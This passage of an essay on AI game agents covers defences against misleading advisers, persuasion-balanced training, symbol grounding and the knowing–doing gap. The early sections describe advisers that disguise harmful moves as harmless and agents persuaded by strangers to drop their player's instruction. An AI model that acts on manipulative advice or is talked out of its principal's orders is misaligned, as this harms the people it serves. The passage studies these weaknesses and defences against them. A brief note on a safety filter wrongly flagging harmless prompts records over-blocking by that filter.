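which is better than 0.6. With trust at 1/3, it offers only 0.43, and the agent should rely on its own judgement. The harness has a setting, τ, that should match the agent's own ability. When the researchers set τ far too low, at 0.2, success under bad advice collapsed to 1.4 per cent.

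With τ matched to each agent's ability, the harness raised success under bad advice from 30.6 to 66.9 per cent. Warning the agent that the adviser might be malicious raised it to about 49 per cent. Both measures also made agents less willing to accept good advice. Success with a good adviser fell from 91.1 to 73.9 per cent with the harness and to about 75 per cent with the warning.

An agent that ignored all advice would succeed 71.2 per cent of the time. If half of all advisers are good, the harness averages 70.4 per cent, so it is no better than ignoring them all. It prevents most of the harm from bad advice but also loses most of the benefit of good advice. It did better than ignoring advice on code, where it averaged 73.3 per cent against 66.7 per cent, and worse on the web tasks.

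The harness can only be as good as the model's ratings. When the researchers reran Sokoban with the newer models, bad advice lowered performance by 20 percentage points and good advice raised it by 18.3. The simple warning worked better than the harness in these runs, because the models rated harmful pushes too favourably. One adviser had made such a push sound like ordinary tidying by telling the player to tuck a box "snugly" against a wall to open up the centre.

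Agents in games can often also check what they are told. A character that hears about sparks can turn round and check the wind before it uses its water. In the money negotiations that Sakhawat and colleagues studied, models that asked for verification defended themselves better than models that refused outright.

### Training an agent to change its mind at the right time

A developer could also train the model to be vigilant. The obvious method, training it to resist a collection of misleading arguments, has the same flaw as the recordings in which every player opened the red door. If all the advice in training is bad, the model can get a perfect score by rejecting all of it without evaluating the arguments.

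Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found that training a model only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, makes the model worse at the other. In their method, persuasion-balanced training, two language models discuss a question and may disagree about the answer. At each turn the researchers generate several alternative replies, so the conversation branches. Because they know the correct answer, they can identify the replies that lead towards it. They then train a model to prefer those replies, whether that means changing its answer or keeping it.

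The trained models resisted misinformation better and gave the best overall results on a mixture of good and bad persuasion. Before training, the result of a discussion between a stronger and a weaker model could depend on which spoke first. After training, the stronger model more consistently improved the weaker one's answers.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025) extended this kind of test to longer conversations and to questions about safety as well as knowledge. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered only 27.3 per cent of a set of difficult knowledge questions correctly when someone kept arguing for wrong answers. The paper's training method, Holistic DPO, again combines examples of misleading persuasion with examples of valid correction.

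Both studies use questions with known answers, but a game agent has to judge advice about actions, and a sensible tip may fail through bad luck. A developer could use a simulator to find out which tips are good by trying each one many times from the same saved moment, then reward the agent for accepting those that improved its chances. Robinson and colleagues recommend training for vigilance but did not test it.

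An agent may disagree fluently even if such training has not worked. In CivAI's educational voice game *We Need to Talk*, players try to persuade AI characters to make the right decision. The designers point out that a character can produce a counterargument to anything the player says. A character that always did this and never gave in would be as insensitive to good reasons as one that agreed with everybody.

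### Why an easily persuaded agent may be disobedient

An agent that changes its behaviour whenever someone gives it a reason can still be disobedient, because obedience depends on who is speaking rather than on the reasons they give. Suppose the player in charge tells the character to keep the campfire burning, and a stranger asks it to put the fire out because the smoke will attract bandits. If the character agrees, the stranger has persuaded it to disobey the player.

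The more strangers a character talks to, the more likely one of them is to persuade it to abandon the player's instruction. If each stranger has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that the character still follows the instruction after 20 strangers is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

An experimenter can separate the two properties by varying the speaker and the reason independently. The table gives the expected response to a request to put out the fire, for three simplified agents that would otherwise leave it burning:

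| Speaker and reason | Obedient agent | Vigilant agent | Gullible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player in charge, no reason | Puts it out | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Player in charge, true reason | Puts it out | Puts it out | Puts it out |
| Stranger, true reason | Leaves it | Puts it out | Puts it out |
| Stranger, false reason | Leaves it | Leaves it | Puts it out |

A test cannot distinguish these agents if only the player in charge speaks and always gives a true reason. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues report a similar gap in existing safety evaluations of language models, which do not capture how susceptible a model is to persuasion.

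Most players would want a mixture of the first two agents. The character should put out the fire when its player asks, without demanding an argument. It should still listen when a stranger mentions that the stream has dried up, because that information helps it carry out the player's instruction. But if a stranger claims that the player has changed the instruction, the character should check with the player before acting.

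## Whether an agent's words refer to things in its world

When SIMA 2 arrived at a fire in the survival game ASKA, it wrote "I found a campfire." A player takes this as a report about the fire. A sceptic would say the model wrote a probable sentence, and only the player connects the word "campfire" with anything in the game. They disagree about reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. People disagreed about this for computer programs long before agents like SIMA 2 existed.

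### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a first language using only a dictionary written in Chinese. Each unknown string of characters they look up is defined by more unknown strings. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compared this to a merry-go-round, because the search leads only to other symbols. He added that access to the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help. Code-breakers sometimes decipher lost languages, but they already speak a language and know the sort of thing people write about.

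Harnad's target was the kind of program that works by rules on symbols, as SHRDLU did. His argument has three premises:

1. Such a program handles symbols by their shape alone. If Winograd had replaced "pyramid" with "zork" throughout SHRDLU, it would have moved the same objects for anyone who typed "zork".
2. People can interpret the symbols, but the interpretation comes from them, just as the marks in a book mean something only to a reader.
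3. Adding more symbols gives the program more shapes to handle but doesn't connect any of them to a thing.

If the premises hold, the program's symbols have no meaning of their own. The symbol grounding problem is how they could acquire one.

Harnad proposed connecting the most basic words to perception. A learner first forms internal copies of what reaches its senses, which let it tell two inputs apart. To identify a horse, it then learns the features that separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both connected to perception in this way, the learner can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes. The new word is then grounded through the old ones, and the learner could recognise the first zebra it saw. Harnad thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the features.

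His test was largely behavioural and asked whether the system could discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He accepted that passing would not prove the system had any subjective experience of meaning. He also left movement aside, assuming that what he said about the senses would apply to it too. He thought the problem mattered mainly for theories of the mind, because a program can be useful without meanings of its own, although he suspected that grounding might improve performance in robotics and machine vision.

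### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells its central story. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways, without ever connecting "coconut" or "tree" with an object.

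The argument also rests on three premises: that the octopus has access only to the form of language (the signals and their order), that meaning connects this form with something outside language, and that patterns in the form don't reveal the connection. It follows that the octopus hasn't learned what the messages mean, and neither has a language model trained only on text.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail to give a suitable answer when asked how to build a coconut catapult, revealing that it hadn't learned what the words mean. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière tell a version in which the castaways might never notice that the octopus is the one replying. This removes a piece of evidence for the argument but doesn't refute its premises, because a fluent answer doesn't by itself show that the words refer to anything.

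The premise that models have access only to text no longer describes many of these systems. SIMA 2 learned from images and recorded play as well as text, and most chatbots are trained further on people's ratings of their answers. The premise still fits the first stage of a text-only model's training, which accounts for most of what it learns about words.

The premise about meaning is only partly right, since some of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried men has learned something about "bachelor" without meeting one. Text contains many such relations. But an agent might know that campfires burn wood, give off smoke and keep wolves away, and still walk to the wrong object when told to go to a campfire.

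### How much text can supply

The argument therefore depends most on the premise that patterns in form don't reveal what words stand for. One reply is that relations between words mirror relations between things. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They wrote out a small grid as text, showed a model which position counted as "left", and checked whether it could apply a related word such as "right". They ran similar tests with colours. Smaller models had difficulty, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, correctly applied several words missing from the examples. Since it had never seen a colour, it must have learned from text how colour words relate to each other.

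A calculation with the eight points of the compass illustrates how this is possible. A learner who knows only that there are eight words and eight directions faces

8! = 40,320

ways of matching them. From text, the learner can find out which points are neighbours, for example that north-east lies between north and east. Only 16 matchings preserve these relations, because the ring of words fits onto the ring of directions in eight positions, either way round. One labelled example leaves two matchings. A second leaves one, provided that it isn't the direct opposite of the first.

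Text rules out nearly all of the possibilities but leaves 16 that it can't distinguish. A sentence such as "the sun rises in the east" only ties the compass words to another word, "sun". Harnad was right that a learner needs some contact with things, but he gave no reason to think it needs much. The GPT-3 experiment is limited because its grid was also text, so the model connected "left" with a position in a string of characters. To use the word in a game, an agent still has to connect it with a direction on the screen.

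### Reference through history and function

A second reply is that a text-trained model doesn't need direct contact with things for its words to refer to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate reference from other relations that researchers also call "grounding", such as the link between a word and a database entry, or the understanding that two speakers reach in conversation. They also object that Harnad's solution, connecting "horse" with a sensory image, only connects one internal representation with another. This is a little unfair to Harnad, who also wrote that the image is connected to horses by causes in the world and by the learner's history of dealing with horses. Those two factors are also central to Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account.

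The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

- The state carries information about the thing, because the right kind of causal connection exists between them.
- The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

The conditions come from theories about animals. In a standard example, a state in a frog's brain carries information about flies and triggers a snap of the tongue. Evolution kept the state because it helped frogs eat, so the state represents flies.

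In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post about their published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model could meet both conditions. People write about campfires because they have seen them, so an internal state that responds to the word "campfire" carries indirect information about campfires. People learn about quarks and ancient cities just as indirectly. Training provides the selection. If developers adjust a model to give accurate answers, training keeps the states whose information helps the model to be right. They suggest more tentatively that training to predict text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only on lists of moves in a board game can form internal states that track the positions on the board, and these states affect which moves the models predict.

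*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. Cojocariu agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but denies that language models meet the second condition in the right way. A frog starves if it fails to catch flies, whereas a language model is trained to produce language that people approve of, so its connection to the world depends on theirs. If the people who rate its answers all wrongly believe that a certain damp wood burns well, training will push the model towards the same mistake, because nothing in the training tests whether the wood burns.

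Other critics think the conditions demand too little. In a comment under the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how such a model differs from an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it guides a machine successfully. One could answer that a controller's states represent temperature or speed in a very simple way. That sounds odd only if representation requires a mind, which Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly deny.

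This modest claim raises a question also found in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023): what does reference achieve if it isn't evidence of understanding? It helps someone studying an agent distinguish an internal state that the agent uses to represent campfires from one that merely varies along with them. Changing the first should alter where the agent walks when someone asks for a campfire, while changing the second may do nothing. Reference also makes it possible to say that the agent has made a mistake, such as taking a torch for a campfire.

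### Images, actions and consequences

A game agent can receive pictures and act on what they show. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither ability guarantees that its words refer to things in the world. A model with image input might represent only patterns of pixels. And if engineers attach a language model to a robot only to translate commands, the robot's movements don't help the model's words refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in vision-language-action models, whose training links perception and action to success. This training preserves some internal states because they help the model produce the right result in the world.

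SIMA 2 is such a model, and its training answers part of Cojocariu's objection. For some tasks in research environments, the agent's reward depended on the simulator's own records. A state that tracked a cube's position was useful only if the cube was there, whatever a person would have said. In ASKA, a Gemini model judged recordings of the agent's practice. The objection is stronger there, because training favoured whatever Gemini judged to be a fire going out. But Cojocariu would not accept a simulator's reward either, because he holds that grounding belongs to living organisms with something at stake in what they encounter.

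An agent can learn from consequences without seeing anything. In Voyager, GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", a phrase that makes sense in English but names nothing in Minecraft, as the error message showed. It is hard to say what refers to things in the game in such systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the language model, one of the components around it, or the whole loop of model, tools and memory.

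Training may also leave open what an agent's words refer to. If every campfire in the training games appears as an orange flicker above grey stones, a state that responds to campfires earns the same reward as one that responds to orange flickers. The agent's history then doesn't settle which of the two the state represents. Philosophers have the same difficulty in saying what a frog's visual state represents, since frogs snap at small dark pellets as well as flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts at all. Testing the agent in an unfamiliar game can help to distinguish the possibilities, for example by including a campfire that has gone out or an orange lantern on a stone wall.

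### Learning names from winning and losing

In *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Austin Hanjie, Victor Zhong and Karthik Narasimhan test whether an agent can discover what words name through play alone. In their game, Messenger, the agent has to pick up a message and deliver it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. A manual in ordinary English explains which character plays which role. The agent sees each character as a symbol and isn't told which symbol belongs to which name.

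Suppose the agent reads in the manual that the dog carries the message and the thief is the enemy. It touches one symbol and loses, which is evidence that this symbol is the thief. In the next game, it reads that the thief carries the message. If it goes straight to the same symbol, it has connected the word "thief" with that symbol and not just learned to avoid it.

The researchers' model, EMMA, learned such connections from rewards and could use them in games with new combinations of roles. Its win rate was 40 per cent higher than those of the comparison models, but it won only about 10 per cent of games on the hardest stage. In 2023, Jessy Lin and colleagues did better on that stage with Dynalang, an agent that learns to predict what it will see and read next. Messenger is now an old and visually simple test, but it has one advantage over a modern commercial game because its characters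 are symbols, which an agent can't recognise from photographs it saw in pretraining.

### Naming, choosing and acting

Harnad's test combines several abilities that an agent can have separately. For a campfire, an experimenter could test three of them:

| Ability | Test | What an agent that passes may still be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Show the agent a fire and ask what it is | Go to the fire instead of the tent when asked |
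| Choosing | Place a campfire, a torch and an oven nearby and say "go to the campfire" | Put the fire out |
| Acting | Say "put out the campfire" in an unfamiliar game | Say what it has put out |

SIMA 1 could go to a campfire in games it had trained on, but it could not write text and therefore could not name one. SIMA 2 could name a campfire in ASKA and walk to it, but it learned to extinguish one only after further practice in the game. An agent that relies on a visual shortcut might name the fire correctly and still head for whatever players usually approach in that scene. (Why models that know the words so often fail at the action is a separate question.)

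As the table shows, a single success rate is weak evidence of whether an agent links words to the right objects. An agent that fails to put out the campfire may have failed to link the word "campfire" to the right object, or it may have made the link but been unable to use a bucket. To help distinguish these cases, the experimenter can check where the agent walked first.

Laura Ruis and colleagues separated some of these abilities in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020). Their test, gSCAN, gives an agent commands such as "walk to the small circle" on a grid of coloured shapes. The agent has to compare the circles in view to find the small one, since the same circle can be the small one in one scene and the big one in another. The researchers withheld certain combinations from training. For example, the agent learned to go to red circles and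 blue squares, but was never told to go to a red square during training.

The standard network did almost perfectly on new examples of familiar combinations and much worse on most combinations withheld from training. It failed completely when the target was to the south-west, where no target had been during training. It had learned to walk south and to walk west, and the words and objects in the command were familiar. It had trouble combining the movements, so the failure is poor evidence that its words lacked reference.

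A year later, Linlu Qiu and colleagues found that a general-purpose transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did well on most of gSCAN's tests, and they described much of the benchmark as nearly solved. gSCAN is now mainly of historical interest, partly for that reason and partly because the network receives each object's colour, shape and size as data and never has to recognise them. The tests in which a robot had to choose a red or a blue object in a new arrangement test much the same ability with pictures, and the models in those tests often failed.

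### The campfire in ASKA

SIMA 2 applied the word "campfire" to an unfamiliar-looking fire in ASKA, which SIMA 1 had trouble doing. According to *SIMA 2*, the fire was still in the distance when the agent wrote that it might be a campfire.

The example is good evidence that SIMA 2's use of "campfire" doesn't depend on one particular picture. Gemini had presumably seen many fires in its pretraining images, so the word covered a much wider range of appearances than game recordings alone could provide. SIMA 2 also identified the fire from a distance, so it probably wasn't relying on the name that games often display when the character stands next to an object. It may still have used such a label to confirm its guess when it got there.

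On-screen text clearly did help in another of the team's examples, from No Man's Sky. A user asked SIMA 2 to check some egg-shaped objects and report what they were made of. It went to one, read the on-screen label and answered that they appeared to be plants containing carbon. SIMA 2 needed the user's description to find the objects, but it got "carbon" from the label.

### The house coloured like a ripe tomato

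When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", the agent went to the red house, although the user never named the colour. It had to infer red from "ripe tomato" and then, as in Harnad's zebra example, combine red with "house" and find the one thing in view that fitted both. It could have learned from text alone that ripe tomatoes are red, but it needed the picture to find the red house.

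One correct choice could also be luck, since an agent that picked at random among four houses would be right a quarter of the time. A better experiment would load the same street of four differently coloured houses four times, asking in turn for the house coloured like a ripe tomato, an unripe tomato, a lemon and the sky. An agent that always went to the most conspicuous house would succeed in only one of the four trials. An agent that chose at random would have a (1/4)⁴ chance, or about 0.4 per cent, of getting all four right.

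The team chose both examples to illustrate what SIMA 2 can do and gives no success rate for either. Suppose that an agent succeeds at such requests only 10 per cent of the time and that a team tries 20 of them. The probability of at least one success to show is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

There is no sign that the SIMA Team searched for rare successes, and SIMA 2's scores in ASKA and Minecraft make an extremely low success rate unlikely. But those scores combine recognition with every other skill a task requires, so a reader can't learn from them how often SIMA 2 would mistake a torch for a campfire, or whether it would pass by a campfire that had gone out.

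### Whether a simulated campfire counts

Even an agent that passed all of these tests would show only that its words refer to things in a game. The campfire in ASKA gives off no real heat, and its flames are images that a program draws. One might say that the agent refers to a stand-in for a campfire, or that it only pretends to refer to a campfire.

The player calls the same object a campfire, so any account of what the agent's word refers to applies to the player's word too. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer. On that view, both player and agent refer to something real, although it isn't a fire. Others treat games as fiction, in which case both take part in a pretence that there is a fire.

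An agent can also be wrong about a game object, which matters more for reference than the object's ability to burn wood. ASKA records whether the fire is lit even when the agent is looking elsewhere, so a programmer could show when the agent was wrong about it. SHRDLU, by contrast, could hardly be mistaken about where a block stood, because its list of facts served both as its description of the table and as the table itself.

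In worlds generated by Genie 3, it is less clear whether an agent's words refer to things. *SIMA 2* reports that further training helped the agent find a red mushroom in one of these worlds, but there is no ordinary game record of the mushroom to compare with the picture. If the agent turns away and the mushroom has vanished when it looks back, it isn't obvious whether the agent has lost track of an object or the object no longer exists.

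SIMA 2 learned the word "campfire" both from texts and pictures of real fires in Gemini's pretraining and from fires in games during its own training. These two sources can conflict. In Minecraft, a player can put out a campfire with a shovel, without water. An agent that had a shovel but went looking for a stream to put out the campfire would be referring to the right object, but relying on what it had learned about real fires.

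## Whether understanding language gives control over action

A language model that has had no training on gameplay can still explain how to put out a campfire: find a bucket, fill it at the stream and pour the water on the flames. If the same model then fails to do this in a game, one might argue as follows:

1. The model understands the instruction.
2. It fails to carry the instruction out.
3. Understanding an instruction is therefore not enough to control action.

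The conclusion that understanding language does not give control over action is in one sense obvious, since a person tied to a chair can understand a request and be unable to act on it. The argument is interesting only if the model had enough time to act and controls it could use.

### Gemini without gameplay training

The main evidence comes from *SIMA 2*. The SIMA Team tested Gemini models with no gameplay training on the automatically checked tasks from SIMA 2's ten training environments. Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 per cent and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent, although the team had worked hard on prompts to help the models format their actions correctly. SIMA 2, which adds gameplay training to Flash-Lite, came close to experienced human players, so this training made far more difference than a bigger model did. The team concludes that current pretraining on text and images does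 not produce this kind of skill.

These figures support the second premise, but a low success rate can't show that the models understood the tasks. The evidence that they did is indirect. SIMA 2's ability to follow instructions in French and German must have come from Gemini. And when Gemini Pro directed SIMA 2 in building a campfire, Gemini Pro planned a long task that it would probably have failed if it had controlled the game itself.

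Working the controls takes knowledge that the instruction does not contain. Suppose an agent is told to "put out the campfire" and the fire is 40 degrees to its left. If the game turns the view 0.1 degrees for each unit of mouse movement, the agent has to move the mouse 400 units to face the fire. At 0.5 degrees per unit, it has to move the mouse only 80. The agent cannot tell how far the view turns per unit from the instruction or a single picture. A person finds out by moving the mouse and watching the screen, and SIMA 2 learned it from recordings and practice.

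### Formal and functional competence

The word "understands" in the first premise is also ambiguous. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, for example that English allows "put the fire out" and "put it out" but not "put out it". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

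The distinction rests partly on studies of the brain. Some people who have lost most of their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic or play chess, and the brain's language areas are not very active during such tasks. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of the time had largely mastered formal competence, but that the models' functional competence was patchy and often depended on extra training or on other software attached to the model.

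If understanding means only formal competence, the first premise is clearly true of Gemini, but the conclusion is unsurprising, because an agent can't learn from grammar that its bucket is empty. If understanding includes being able to carry out the request, a model that fails has not understood it, and the premises contradict each other. The argument needs a meaning between these two, in which a model understands a request if it knows what would satisfy it and which steps lead there, and can show this by answering questions. The argument then depends on whether a model with this knowledge uses it when it acts.

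### Rotten food in NetHack

Researchers call the failure to use such knowledge the knowing–doing gap. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) described it in tests of language models on six games. The hardest was NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. The models read a description of the scene and a map made of typed characters, then replied with an action in words, so they needed no skill with a mouse. They also didn't need quick reactions, because NetHack waits for each move.

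The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got about 1.5 per cent of the way through the game on average. Models often left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game at once, and many died from eating rotten food. When asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the models correctly said that both were disastrous. Some models died from overeating even though the prompt had advised them against it.

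Eating rotten food is weaker evidence than it seems that the models failed to act on what they knew. NetHack does not display the age of a corpse, so a player has to remember when the monster died, and the models could see only their last 16 observations. A model might know that old meat is dangerous but be unable to tell that a particular corpse is old. Leaving the dungeon is harder to explain by missing information, although a model might recognise a danger when asked about it and still not think of it during play. The models all date from 2024, so their scores are out of date.

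### Right calculation, wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a much simpler task. A room has several buttons, each paying out a different amount on average, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. The difficulty is dividing the presses between the best button found so far and others that might be better.

A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a common form, the score of button i is

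mᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where mᵢ is its average payout so far, nᵢ is the number of times the player has pressed it and t is the total number of presses. After 20 presses, a button that has paid 0.6 on average over ten presses scores 0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37. One that paid 0.3 on its only press scores 0.3 + 2.45 = 2.75, so the method tries it again. An untried button comes before both, because the second term has no upper limit as nᵢ approaches zero.

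The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. But when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it made what Schmied and colleagues call the greedy choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (Their introduction puts this share at 64 per cent.)

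The action was a single word, so a difficult interface can't explain the result. Under the definitions used, the greedy choice can differ from the right one only when the model has never pressed the right button. This suggests that most of the errors came from reluctance to try something new rather than a general inability to act on knowledge. In a related experiment, the researchers made the model start by trying every button once, and it then did nearly as well as UCB.

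Training also reduced the greedy behaviour. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the smaller Gemma models, rewarding them for the results of actions they chose after written reasoning. When the model earned an extra point for pressing each untried button, the share of buttons it tried rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. In noughts and crosses, the smallest model's average result against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game.

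### The gap in 2026

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the button test with three buttons and two small models. After reasoning correctly, Qwen 2.5-7B pressed the right button 41.6 per cent of the time, and a version trained with the paper's method did so 50.3 per cent of the time. Random pressing would succeed a third of the time. However, the models reasoned correctly in fewer than 17 per cent of steps, so they usually lacked the knowledge to act on.

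Larger models that write out their reasoning may have a much smaller gap, at least on some tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognised that a task needed an outside tool and whether they then used one. It measured

p(knows but acts wrongly) − p(does not know but acts rightly).

On tasks that all required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version trained to reason first. The difference can be near zero even if the model doesn't always act on what it knows, because the two kinds of mismatch may be equally common.

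The fullest test of recent models is a simulated business. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had models order stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Each week the model saw signs of hidden trouble, such as congestion at the port or a failing supplier, and had to write down what it believed was happening before it placed an order. The researchers compared its total cost with two programs. One ordered by a fixed rule and ignored every sign of trouble. The other received the same weekly information as the model, calculated the probability of each problem and chose the cheapest response:

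skill = (cost of fixed rule − cost of model) / (cost of fixed rule − cost of calculating program)

A score of 0 therefore means the model did no better than the fixed rule, and 1 means it matched the calculating program.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each detected between 84 and 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Their skill scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, and two of the four did worse than the rule that ignored the signs. These two named the problems slightly faster than the others.

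Some of the loss came from doing too little. In the scenarios with long-lasting trouble, every model ran out of stock in 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks when it had correctly identified a problem. The two weakest models ran out least often in such weeks, but they seem to have paid too much to avoid running out. A unit costs $4 to ship by sea and $15 by air, and each missed sale costs $20. Flying in 20 units to prevent five missed sales would cost $220 more than sea freight and save only $100, even if the model were right about the shortage.

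Deb and Krishnan attribute the shortfall to how the models act on beliefs, not how they form them. But part of the measured gap comes from the models' lack of precise information. The calculating program had the exact probability that each problem would begin, continue or end, while the models had only a description in words. A model could correctly write "the port is congested" and still order the wrong amount because it lacked information about how long the congestion was likely to last.

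*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looked inside the models for the cause. Researchers could still read an accurate estimate of a game's hidden facts from the layers where the action takes shape, but the models did not fully use it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a more specific cause, that language models are bad at choosing at random. In rock–paper–scissors, a model may correctly identify that it should play each option a third of the time and still play rock more often. This can't explain the button test, where the method always gives a best button and no random choice is needed.

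A model can have a small gap between mentioning the correct action and choosing it, yet still often choose wrongly. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested cancer-treatment decisions and found that between 3.1 and 9.1 per cent of answers mentioned the correct next step but left it out of the final decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, mainly because it committed more readily to some action, often a wrong one.

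An agent can also know the rules of a game and still play it badly. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the rulebook, card list and map for the game Earthborne Rangers, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. The models scored far below an expert's 20 points out of 21 and did not improve over 30 games.

### The same model with a better memory

The strongest objection to the argument is that a model may fail because of the software that connects it to the game. Paglieri and colleagues recorded an extreme case in which Google's Gemini 1.5 models completed none of the tasks in a text game about exploring and cooking, because Google's service flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. In the same study, GPT-4o's average score across the games fell from 32.3 to 22.6 per cent when it received a picture as well as the text description.

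ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, provides a clearer test of this objection. A model has to work out each game's goal and rules by trying things, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The model plays through a harness, software that shows it each state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra had to decide what to write in its notes. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it became too long.

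| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with no change to the model or the games. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3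 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it.

A change of harness can be mistaken for progress between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, launch coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a large improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97 per cent or more for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by November 2026. These include 99.95 per cent for GPT-6, so the top scores on the list probably do not come from the Standard harness.

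### What remains of the argument

Given these results, it is safer to read Gemini Pro's 7.0 per cent as a lower bound on what the model could do under the right conditions than as a measure of what it lacked. The model may have recognised the campfire and identified the right action, but replied too slowly or lost track of its earlier moves.

The objection has limits too. ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move and describes the game as text, so a better memory may not help nearly as much in a game that requires quick, precise mouse movements. The players also receive no instructions, so Astra's score is evidence that it can discover a goal and act on it, but doesn't show whether it would obey a request to do something else.

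A different interface can also carry out some of the steps for the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models often write a correct procedure that they cannot reliably follow step by step, and that running the procedure as a program avoids the problem. The Gemini 4 Argon agents that finished Minecraft ran their procedures as programs, so their success owed much to the software library that moved their characters.

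Researchers could find out why the untrained Gemini models did poorly by changing one condition at a time on the same SIMA 2 tasks. They could pause the game while the model writes, preserve its reasoning between actions, or replace key presses with commands such as "walk to the campfire". If pausing raised success from 7 to 50 per cent, slow responses were the main obstacle. If only the commands helped, the model lacked skill with the controls. If the model still failed with all three changes but could describe every step correctly, that would be good evidence of a knowing–doing gap.

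This test is becoming harder to run on a model that knows only language. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from pictures alone and won a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But OpenAI also trains its models to use tools, so these successes do not show that learning from text is enough. The argument's conclusion holds in a limited form. Understanding a request does not by itself teach a model to use unfamiliar controls, but this does not mean that every model needs training on gameplay before it can play.

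### The cost of training for action

Training a model to press keys can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to *SIMA 2*, other researchers have found that training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. The SIMA Team therefore mixed gameplay with some of the material used to pretrain Gemini. It then compared SIMA 2 with the original Gemini model on three difficult written tests. The table shows the share of Gemini's score that SIMA 2 lost:

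| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | 25.5% | 15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 16.3% | 19.5% |

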